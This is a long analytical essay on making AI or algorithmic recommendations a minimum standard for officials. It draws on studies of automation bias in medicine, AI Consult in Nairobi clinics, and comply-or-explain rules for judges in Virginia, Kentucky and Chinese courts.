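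In an invented example, each of 100 files contains one document that decides the claim. A referee working alone finds it in 70 files and the AI finds it in 80. If they miss documents independently, the referee would find 14 of the 20 that the AI misses, and together they would find 94. An office could lose those 14 if the referee relied on the AI's findings.

| What the referee does after seeing the AI's points | Documents found |
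|---|---|
| Searches the file as carefully as before | 94 |
| Searches half as effectively | 87 |
| Checks only the AI's points | 80 |

Even a referee who checks only the AI's points does better than one without an AI, so the floor has helped. But 14 claimants have lost the benefit of a search that the referee used to make. Neither a reasons floor nor a performance floor would reveal that loss, because the referee has answered every point and the office has matched the AI.

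### Clinicians who received wrong advice

In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies of automation bias. Where they could pool the results, wrong advice from a decision support system raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice. Most of the systems were simple by current standards. *Black Box Warning* describes an older study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. One result was unnecessary treatment with drugs that prevent blood clots.

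A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect among radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

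| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the images, so they had evidence against the wrong suggestions. But the experiment compared wrong advice with right advice, so some of the gap comes from the help that the right advice gave. The researchers had also taught the participants to trust the system before making it wrong in 30 per cent of the remaining cases, an error rate that would make an AI a poor candidate for a benchmark.

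Experience gave more protection in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 cases with and without AI markings. When the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called only 23.3 per cent of the scans unremarkable, compared with 63.3 per cent without the AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3 per cent either way. Each figure rests on just 30 readings, but this study did include an unaided comparison. It suggests that false alarms may greatly affect inexperienced readers' judgments while having little effect on experts'. This could matter for agencies, which often give routine claims to their newest staff.

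#### Wrong advice from a language model

A trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025 tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

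Blinded graders gave doctors who saw the unaltered recommendations an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for doctors who saw the flawed set. The adjusted difference was 14 points. Since the flawed set contained errors in only half of the cases, the loss on those cases may have been about 28 points if the two groups did equally well on the rest. Doctors who saw the flawed set also named the correct diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1 per cent of cases compared with 90.5 per cent.

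The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. It does show that optional use and a 20-hour course aren't enough to make doctors filter out a model's errors. An official under an outcome floor would have less freedom than these doctors, who could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason.

Clinicians don't always defer to AI. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76 per cent with access and 74 per cent without, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access evidently made too little use of good advice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot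 that prepares patients for specialist visits, and found no sign that doctors were adopting its assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from the notes of those who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though the test might miss a doctor who deferred in a few cases.

### Whether unaided skill declines

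Officials who stop forming their own views may also get worse at forming them. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark possible growths on the video. Before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, HMP Global Learning Network reports, the rate in examinations they performed without AI was 22.4 per cent, a fall of about a fifth.

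Doctors were still using the software for some patients, so the study can't show what happens after a long period without it. Patients were also not randomly assigned to the before and after groups. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, warned that other factors might have influenced the result. Research by Okumura and colleagues suggests the opposite. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes it as a reassuring signal that doctors learn from such software over time.

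Deskilling is therefore a plausible risk of using AI output as a minimum standard, but it has not been established. An agency could monitor for it by having officials decide a random sample of files each month without seeing the AI output. The agency could also check the AI against these independent decisions.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The nearest working example of a floor is AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever the officer finishes an important part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the record and returns one of three signals:

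- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

After a red alert, the officer can change the plan or keep it. This is weaker than a comply-or-explain rule because the officer doesn't have to give a reason. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. Njeri, a Penda clinician, told a reporter that the tool had helped her catch a child's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Michigan Public's 2026 account adds that a specialist confirmed the defect.

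Penda's managers had to decide how deficient a record must be to justify an interruption. They set the system to show a red alert when vital signs were missing. Early versions also produced red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These criticisms were reasonable, but meeting them all would have changed the officers' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. The minimum was a compromise between the standard of practice the model applied and what a busy clinic could manage. Penda had previously tried an optional version, which officers used in about 60 per cent of visits.

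#### Fewer errors in the notes

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, checked the records of a random sample of visits for errors. Korom and colleagues also recorded the tool's final signal for each visit, including the signal that a clinician without the tool would have seen.

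| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with the tool | Errors when the final signal was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 10.3% | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The reductions are relative. For treatment, the figures imply that the share of visits with an error fell from about 57 to 49 per cent, or one fewer visit with an error in every 14.

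The last column shows the danger of stopping at the minimum. The panel's doctors found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the tool had raised no concern about treatment. For tests, the colour had no clear relation to the error rate. An officer who took the green tick as approval would overlook many problems. The error rates are uncertain, because two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

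At first, the tool had little effect on treatment. Clinicians who had it left a red alert unresolved almost as often as colleagues without it would have, in 35 to 40 per cent of visits. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved and how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20 per cent, while that of the group without the tool stayed at 40. Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts, so these measures may not explain the whole fall. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3 per cent in the first month, which could have been due to chance, to 12.7 per cent afterwards.

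Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that began with a red alert also fell from 45 to 35 per cent, with no similar fall in the other group. This may be a sign of learning, the opposite of the Polish result. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that passed GPT-4o's checks. When Korom and colleagues had another OpenAI model grade the visits, its grades showed a 21.5 per cent reduction in treatment errors, well above the human panel's figure.

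In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of those treated without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The calls reached fewer than 40 per cent of patients. OpenAI funded the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis.

#### The later trial

A randomised trial designed to measure the effect on patients' health followed almost at once. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham.

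Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0 per cent of the others, but the two groups were distributed very differently across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, though the difference was not statistically significant. The estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

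The records did improve, with experts more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents it cost to run the model. But officers were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly to patients with fever, or at diagnosing high blood pressure and malnutrition.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's choice unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 in which the officer followed the advice fully, the remaining 521 would be about 65 per cent of the 805 cases in which the officer followed it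 only partly or not at all.

So the main problem in Nairobi was officers ignoring good advice rather than following bad advice. That strengthens the case for requiring them to explain why they leave a red alert unresolved. It also helps to explain the disappointing effect on patients, because the trial added no incentives or enforcement to make officers act on the advice. However, most of Penda's patients recover whatever the officer does, so a better plan on paper may change little for someone with a cold.

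#### What an outside reader of the file can miss

A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, gives another reason to be careful with ratings of written records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers examine 660 patients and write a care plan for each. A language model commented on each plan, and the worker could then revise it. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated each patient, then compared the two plans without knowing which was the revised one.

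The health workers liked the model's advice and changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory results were mixed. The advice led workers to drop malaria tests that would have come back negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that did come back negative.

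The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them. Although the researchers had trained the workers to treat the advice as possibly wrong, they were only slightly better than chance at picking the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

The academic doctors' view may be the relevant one for an official who decides only from documents. But where there is a hearing, an auditor reading the decision letters could see the same illusory improvement, because the letters would cover more points and cite more of the file while the referee's judgment of the person in the room was no better or worse than before.

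### Whether design can limit the harm

One reply to these findings is that they depend on how the AI's answer reaches the person. Some simple measures seem to reduce automation bias. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, reviews flight simulator experiments in which people showed less of it when they were responsible for the accuracy of their decisions, or when instructors explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Working in a crew did not help, which suggests that a second signature on a benefit refusal may add little if both officials have seen the same AI draft.

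#### Committing to an answer first

A more ambitious measure is to have the official decide before seeing the benchmark output. *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?* (Kahn, 2025), a Fortune column, suggests that this is the wrong order. It describes a study in which doctors and ChatGPT together outperformed either alone, but only when ChatGPT gave its opinion first.

Kahn doesn't name the study. The closest match is a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, and its published results don't support that summary. The researchers gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with instructions to compare its reasoning with theirs. The average scores were:

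| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors answer first, then see the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors see the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both arrangements helped the doctors. The three-point difference between them was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below ten points. Neither arrangement beat the AI alone. Kahn's claim has some support in one part of the results, since doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Doctors who answered first improved their score on that part in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

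The trial also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers. In a sample of cases where the AI gave its opinion first, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses only 3 per cent of the time. When it had already received the doctor's answers, the figure was 48 per cent, despite instructions to analyse the case independently. An agency that wants an independent benchmark should therefore generate it before giving the AI the official's draft. AI Consult can't provide such a benchmark, because it works by reading what the clinician has written.

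Committing to an answer before seeing advice doesn't stop people from abandoning a good one. The Nigerian health workers had written a full plan before they saw any advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, re-examined an earlier experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would break their release conditions. Having people predict before they saw the algorithm's figure had produced the most accurate human predictions in that experiment. Yet when someone's first prediction was better than the algorithm's, seeing the algorithm's figure made it worse 32 per cent of the time. A first answer is still useful in practice because it stays on record, so an agency can later count how often the AI improved or worsened a decision.

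#### Advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen used such first answers to decide when to give advice. They trained a program on past predictions to recognise cases in which the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. In their own experiment, 1,096 online participants each judged 50 defendants. One group saw the algorithm's figure only when the program predicted that it would help, which was 37 per cent of the time.

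On a scale where 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.719 without advice, 0.770 when they always saw advice after their first answer, and 0.781 when they saw it selectively. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The improvement from always showing advice to showing it selectively was small but statistically significant. Participants also accepted advice 74 per cent of the time when it was selective, compared with 31 per cent when it was always shown.

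The selective advice changed the kind of mistakes people made as well as the number. Participants who received it wrongly treated 23 per cent of harmless defendants as risky, compared with 38 per cent for participants who always saw the algorithm's figure. But they missed 51 per cent of the defendants who did break their conditions, compared with 42 per cent. A court might or might not accept that trade-off. The participants were also paid internet users rather than judges. A judge who knows that the program gives advice only when the advice is expected to help might take the absence of advice as approval, as an officer at Penda might take the green tick.

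#### Strong AI work and average results

An experiment at Yale suggests that people using a good AI can also do much worse than the AI does alone. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers complete professional tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 and people with it 4.34. The models' own answers improved greatly from the weakest model to the strongest, and the best averaged more than 6, but people averaged about 4.35 whether they worked with a strong model or a weak one.

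Merali concludes that participants improved weak models' output but made strong models' output worse, bringing it closer to their own level. A lack of incentive does not obviously explain this, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. However, participants worked with a chatbot and were not given a finished answer to review. Merali collected the models' own answers separately. Some participants may have asked for help with only part of the task, and so never obtained the excellent answer the model could have produced.

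An official held to an AI minimum standard would normally receive the AI's complete output, so the Yale result may overstate what would be lost. A direct test would give officials finished AI decisions of known quality, let them make changes, and have blinded experts grade both versions. If the edited versions were usually worse, an agency would have good reason to ask officials to justify their changes. If officials corrected most of the AI's serious errors and made only minor points of drafting worse, requiring justifications could do more harm than good.

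## Requiring judges to explain departures from a machine recommendation

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a judge must record reasons for departing from the benchmark output but not for accepting it. The rule is supposed to preserve departures based on something the machine missed and discourage the others.

A requirement to explain departures may not change decisions if explaining takes almost no effort, because judges can write a stock phrase and decide as they would have anyway. If explaining takes an hour, or the explanation goes to a superior who dislikes departures, judges may instead accept recommendations that they believe are wrong.

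How much effort an explanation should take depends on how well judges know their own reliability. Suppose a judge and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The judge feels 55 per cent sure of being right on 25 of them, 65 per cent sure on another 25, 75 per cent sure on another 25 and 85 per cent sure on the last 25. If explaining takes no effort, the judge departs from the AI every time. If explaining is a nuisance, the judge departs only when at least 70 per cent sure, and accepts the AI's answer on the other 50 questions.

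| | Right answers if explaining is free | Right answers if explaining is a nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's confidence is accurate | 70 | 60 |
| The judge's real chance of being right is 20 points lower | 50 | 60 |

The same requirement to explain departures leads to ten fewer correct decisions when the judge is well calibrated and ten more when the judge is overconfident. Most of the evidence on which kind of judge is more common comes from American bail and sentencing.

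### Virginia's sentencing score

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and from July 2002 courts statewide used a risk score to help choose which ones. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response, but public safety did not detectably improve and incarceration did not fall.

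An earlier working paper with the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), describes the system. The score covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no violent record and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal history. Being under 30 added more points (13) than having served five or more earlier terms of incarceration (nine). If the total fell below a cutoff, the officer or prosecutor ticked a box on the cover sheet recommending "alternative punishment". This meant probation or a similar sanction, or possibly a shorter term in jail for someone facing prison.

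Virginia had a comply-or-explain rule, but it applied to the guidelines and not to the score. A judge who went outside the guidelines' range had to justify the sentence in writing. A low score widened that range to include diversion (the alternative punishment), which made leniency easier, but judges didn't have to explain refusing it. If the guidelines recommended one to two years and the defendant had a low score, the judge could impose either probation or 18 months without explaining.

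Judges followed only 44 per cent of the recommendations for diversion, but kept within the guidelines in about 80 per cent of cases. Having to write reasons may explain the difference, but the evidence is weak because a range is easier to comply with than a single recommendation, and because lawyers negotiate many sentences with the guidelines in front of them. In 2009 the legislature also began to consider a judge's compliance when deciding on reappointment, yet the compliance rate stayed at around 80 per cent.

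#### How sentences moved

Defendants who scored just below the cutoff were otherwise very similar to those who scored just above it, so the recommendation probably explains any sudden difference in their sentences. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

Overall incarceration did not fall, because judges became harsher towards defendants without a recommendation. They had apparently started to treat the lack of one as advice to incarcerate. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest.

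Something similar happened with a separate score for sex offenders. That score could only raise the top of the recommended range, but sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political protection if they were lenient and the offender committed another crime.

Both results suggest a risk in one-sided floors that require judges to justify only the harsher decision. If judges treat the lack of a recommendation as a recommendation of jail, a rule that brings leniency to some people may lead to harsher treatment of those it doesn't cover.

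Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that moving prison terms from low-risk to high-risk people reduced crime, although it should have done so even with the same number of people locked up. In their working paper's main estimate, the share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point.

#### Whose recommendations judges rejected

Judges may have had good reason to depart from the risk score if they knew things about a defendant's risk that it left out. To test whether this explained the departures, Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score from richer data, but it did not predict when judges departed from the first. Age did predict departures, as defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence.

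The appendix to the published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2023), compares sentence lengths for defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. Converted to percentages, the differences are roughly as follows:

| Defendant | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

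Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because immature people are less to blame for what they do, but youth raised a defendant's risk score. Judges who were lenient with a 19-year-old despite a high score were therefore probably pursuing a different aim, and may have predicted the risk of reoffending well.

If Virginia had required judges to give a written reason for each departure from the score, the legislature could have read reasons such as "he is 19" and accepted or forbidden them. But no judge would have written "he is Black". A court can find such a racial pattern only by comparing many defendants' sentences, so written explanations don't remove the need for statistics.

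#### Fading use and strict adherence

The recommendation had its largest effect in the first two years. In most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could no longer reliably detect a jump in sentences at the cutoff, and by 2017 the share of low-scoring defendants who received diversion had gradually fallen from 45–50 to 35–40 per cent. The effects of training and novelty may have worn off, or judges may have decided that the score didn't help them. In a survey of Virginia judges, one compared using the score to consulting psychics, and 38 per cent said they relied primarily on their own experience.

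The judges had some reason to doubt the score. Its AUC was only about 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Stevenson and Doleac's own machine-learning version, which had more data, reached 0.59. They point out that scores look weaker when everyone in the sample is fairly similar, as these nonviolent offenders were. Even so, a minimum standard built on a score like this would require judges to justify departing from a poor predictor.

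In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, strictly following the score would have sent fewer people to jail and prison but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Their working paper estimates that the score, as judges actually used it, raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Full adherence would have raised it by 15 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who review the same simulations, add that full adherence would have slightly increased reoffending.

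How far incarceration would have fallen depends on what "adherence" means, because diversion from prison could mean probation or a jail term. If every low-scoring defendant had avoided incarceration, the rate would have fallen by about 19 percentage points. If those facing prison had instead received a year in jail, it would have fallen by about 7. In one of the appendix's four versions, it would have risen. To turn this score into an outcome floor, a legislature would first have had to define adherence and decide whether youth was a sufficient reason for departing from the floor.

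### Kentucky's two-word explanations

From June 2011, a Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for defendants with a low or moderate risk score, and judges who disagreed had to give a reason. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that this took little effort, because judges set bail over the phone in a few minutes and could simply say "flight risk" to the court officer.

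Judges could already ask for the risk level before the reform, and Albright estimates that they used it in about 80 per cent of cases. The effect of the recommendation could therefore be separated from the effect of the prediction. Compared with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, low- and moderate-risk defendants became about 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, from a base of 31 per cent. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk level, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised such releases by 30 to 40 per cent in relative terms in cases near the cutoff.

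The increase was also about 15 points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors at all. A judge didn't need a score to see that these people were low-risk, so new information can hardly explain the change. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge can expect if a release goes wrong. In a simplified form of the model, the judge requires money bail when:

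chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost of detention

Suppose a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing court or committing a crime, and the judge counts the blame for that as 10. The expected blame is then 2. If money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the judge counts that as a harm of 3, the expected harm is 1.5, so the judge requires money bail. If an official recommendation of release halves the blame, the expected blame drops to 1 and the judge releases the defendant without money bail, even though the judge's opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

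Officials can face public criticism for departing from a machine recommendation. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after someone given low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained, among other things, that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. An official may fear this kind of publicity far more than having to give reasons on a form.

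Even so, Kentucky's judges rejected most of the recommendations. In a policy brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the median judge followed the default of releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail in only 37 per cent of cases. Some judges followed it more than 70 per cent of the time, and others almost never did.

The effect on who was in jail was even smaller. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63 to 67 per cent, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 percentage points. Within a couple of years, the share had fallen below its original level. The brief's figures are compatible with Albright's, because some of the people whom judges newly excused from paying would otherwise have paid and been released.

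In Kentucky, then, the duty to explain was largely a formality, and the recommendation worked mainly by protecting judges who already leaned towards release. The brief contrasts this with New Jersey, where jail populations fell sharply after a bail reform that also used risk scores. New Jersey's governors appoint its judges, and both governors of the period championed the reform, whereas Kentucky's judges face elections. The comparison is only suggestive, because New Jersey changed many other things at once, but it fits the idea that judges care more about who evaluates them than about how the rule is worded.

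### Which judges beat the algorithm

Virginia's judges could lawfully pursue several aims, so it is hard to call their departures mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail in a large mid-Atlantic city where the law allows only one aim, to prevent defendants from missing court or being arrested again. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 18 per cent of its recommendations overall, including 12 per cent of those for release and more than half of those for detention.

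Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at equal release rates, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. If a judge released 85 of 100 defendants, the researchers compared those 85 with the 85 whom the algorithm rated safest. The judge had jailed some of the algorithm's 85, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. They could do this from the cases of judges who released nearly everyone with a low risk score, because the city assigned cases almost at random.

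Of the 62 judges, an estimated 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. On the whole, the defendants they detained were less risky than those they released. The released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9 per cent, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent for all defendants, including those in jail.

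The remaining 10 per cent of judges (standard error 6 percentage points) beat the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges, because a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second.

The good judges seem to have differed from the others mainly in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't use. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to risk, and too little to aggravating factors that court staff had noted in the file. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no measurable benefit. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and didn't differ in experience, politics or legal training, though former police officers were less likely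 to be among the good judges.

Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges what they considered important when setting money bail. The better judges stressed mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay, while the weaker ones put much more weight on demographic factors, including race.

Different aims probably don't explain the weaker judges' results. These judges still did worse when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent crime, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. They also weren't sacrificing accuracy for racial equality, because the more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial disparities.

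#### What a rule could do with these judges

Most of this city's judges resemble the overconfident judge in the invented example, so making it harder to depart from the recommendation might well improve their decisions. That would work only if they gave up their worst departures first, and judges whose departures are no better than random may not know which those are. Limiting the number of departures would be no better targeted, because good and bad judges depart at about the same rate.

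Specific reasons would be more useful. A court could require judges to name the fact behind each override, either by choosing from a list that includes "out-of-state address" and "untreated addiction" or by writing in another. After a few thousand cases, the court could check which reasons had led to better decisions. Depending on the results, it might stop accepting an out-of-state address as a sufficient reason and teach every judge to ask about addiction. "Flight risk" would be useless for this purpose because it only restates the conclusion.

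The check is harder for overrides that put people in jail, because no one can observe what those people would have done if released (the selective labels problem). The court would have to compare judges who accept a given reason with judges who don't. It would also have to watch for judges who learn which reasons the system accepts and cite those, since their stated reasons could then improve without any change in their decisions.

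### Why judges seem to defer less than doctors

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that risk scores have modest effects on bail and sentencing, and they find no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. Their evidence against automation bias includes the fading use of the scores in Virginia and the Dane County trial, where the score made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. They also cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending where courts used such tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

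This looks very different from the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions most of the time, partly because researchers measured different things. The medical researchers planted errors and counted how often people followed them, while those studying courts mostly counted how often judges agreed with recommendations of any quality. Virginia's judges followed 44 per cent of the recommendations for diversion, but they could have followed the bad ones as readily as the good ones. A low rate of agreement limits the damage automation bias can do, but doesn't prove that judges are free of it.

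Sentencing also differs from radiology. A radiologist and the software are looking for the same tumour, whereas a sentencing judge has to consider blame and deterrence as well as risk. A judge who rejects a risk score may simply think it doesn't settle what the sentence should be. Judges also received the scores as a number or a ticked box with no argument, while medical software marks a spot on the image or writes out a diagnosis, which might persuade the doctor.

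A language model could remove both obstacles. It can discuss a defendant's youth, the victim's losses and the purpose of the sentence, and write this up as a judgment ready to sign. Judges' record with the old scores is therefore weak evidence that they would resist a current system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that good studies exist for only a few tools, almost all of them American. Medicine is not uniform either, since the clinical officers in Nairobi ignored much good advice.

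The American courts also never required explanations that took judges much effort. Virginia required no explanation for rejecting the score, Kentucky accepted two words, and judges in the mid-Atlantic city could override the recommendation as they liked. Testing the fear that the effort of explaining would push judges to conform requires evidence from a system in which departing is difficult.

### China's deviation alerts

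Chinese courts have come closest to such a system. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* describes it, drawing on fieldwork and documents. Before ruling, a judge uses software that selects similar cases from past judgments. If the draft judgment diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, the system issues a deviation alert, and some platforms also propose a correction. The judge must then justify the difference to the court's leadership before going ahead.

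In a hypothetical theft case, a judge drafts a sentence of ten months. The software finds 200 thefts of similar value, for which the average sentence was 16 months and most sentences were between 14 and 18 months. Ten months is far below that range, so the judge receives an alert and has to explain the draft sentence to a superior.

If this thief had repaid the victim in full, and the software had matched cases on repayment as well as value, it might have found 30 cases with an average sentence of 11 months, and the judge would have received no alert. Whether a judge has to explain a sentence therefore depends on the criteria used to match cases. Luo found that these criteria are often set by internal court authorities rather than by law.

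The benchmark here is a pattern in past human rulings, not an AI's opinion of the case. If most judges have been too harsh on thieves who repay, the alert will discourage later judges from correcting the mistake. Each judge who gives in also adds another 16-month sentence to the rulings the software will later draw on.

Luo also describes systems that draft entire judgments, from the facts to the verdict. These systems are still experimental but spreading quickly. Judges at one court in Jiangsu province called their system "multiple-choice justice" because it left little room for their own views.

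Requiring judges to persuade a superior comes close to setting a minimum standard for the outcome. Chinese judges have to explain a departure to people with authority over the court before deciding, whereas American judges who departed from a score gave a reason for the record, if they gave one at all, and their decision stood. According to Luo, judges now start from the recommended outcome and look for precedents that support it. A reader of the finished judgment would see orderly reasoning but no sign of the ten-month draft.

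Luo's account is short and gives no figures for how many courts work this way or how often an alert changes a sentence. It is good evidence of the kind of pressure judges face, but not of its strength. A court could measure that pressure by saving each draft that triggered an alert and comparing it with the final judgment. If judges changed nearly all of these drafts, even those that an independent panel preferred to the final judgment, the burden of explaining would be too heavy.

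#### Whether judges must consult AI in every case

Western media have often described the Chinese system in stronger terms. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. Taken literally, that would be a nationwide outcome floor with a comply-or-explain rule. The report had a well-placed source, an article by the head of the Supreme People's Court's information centre, but the court's published rules are narrower.

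The Supreme People's Court issued national rules on similar-case retrieval in July 2020. They require a search when:

- the judge plans to refer the case to a meeting of specialist judges or to the court's adjudication committee;
- there is no clear or settled rule for deciding the case;
- the court's president or a division head demands a search as part of their supervision;
- the case needs a search for some other reason.

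Routine cases with a settled rule don't obviously fall under any of these. But the last two items can be read broadly, so a court president could probably order a search in every case. The search needn't involve an AI recommendation, since a judge can look for similar cases in an ordinary database of judgments.

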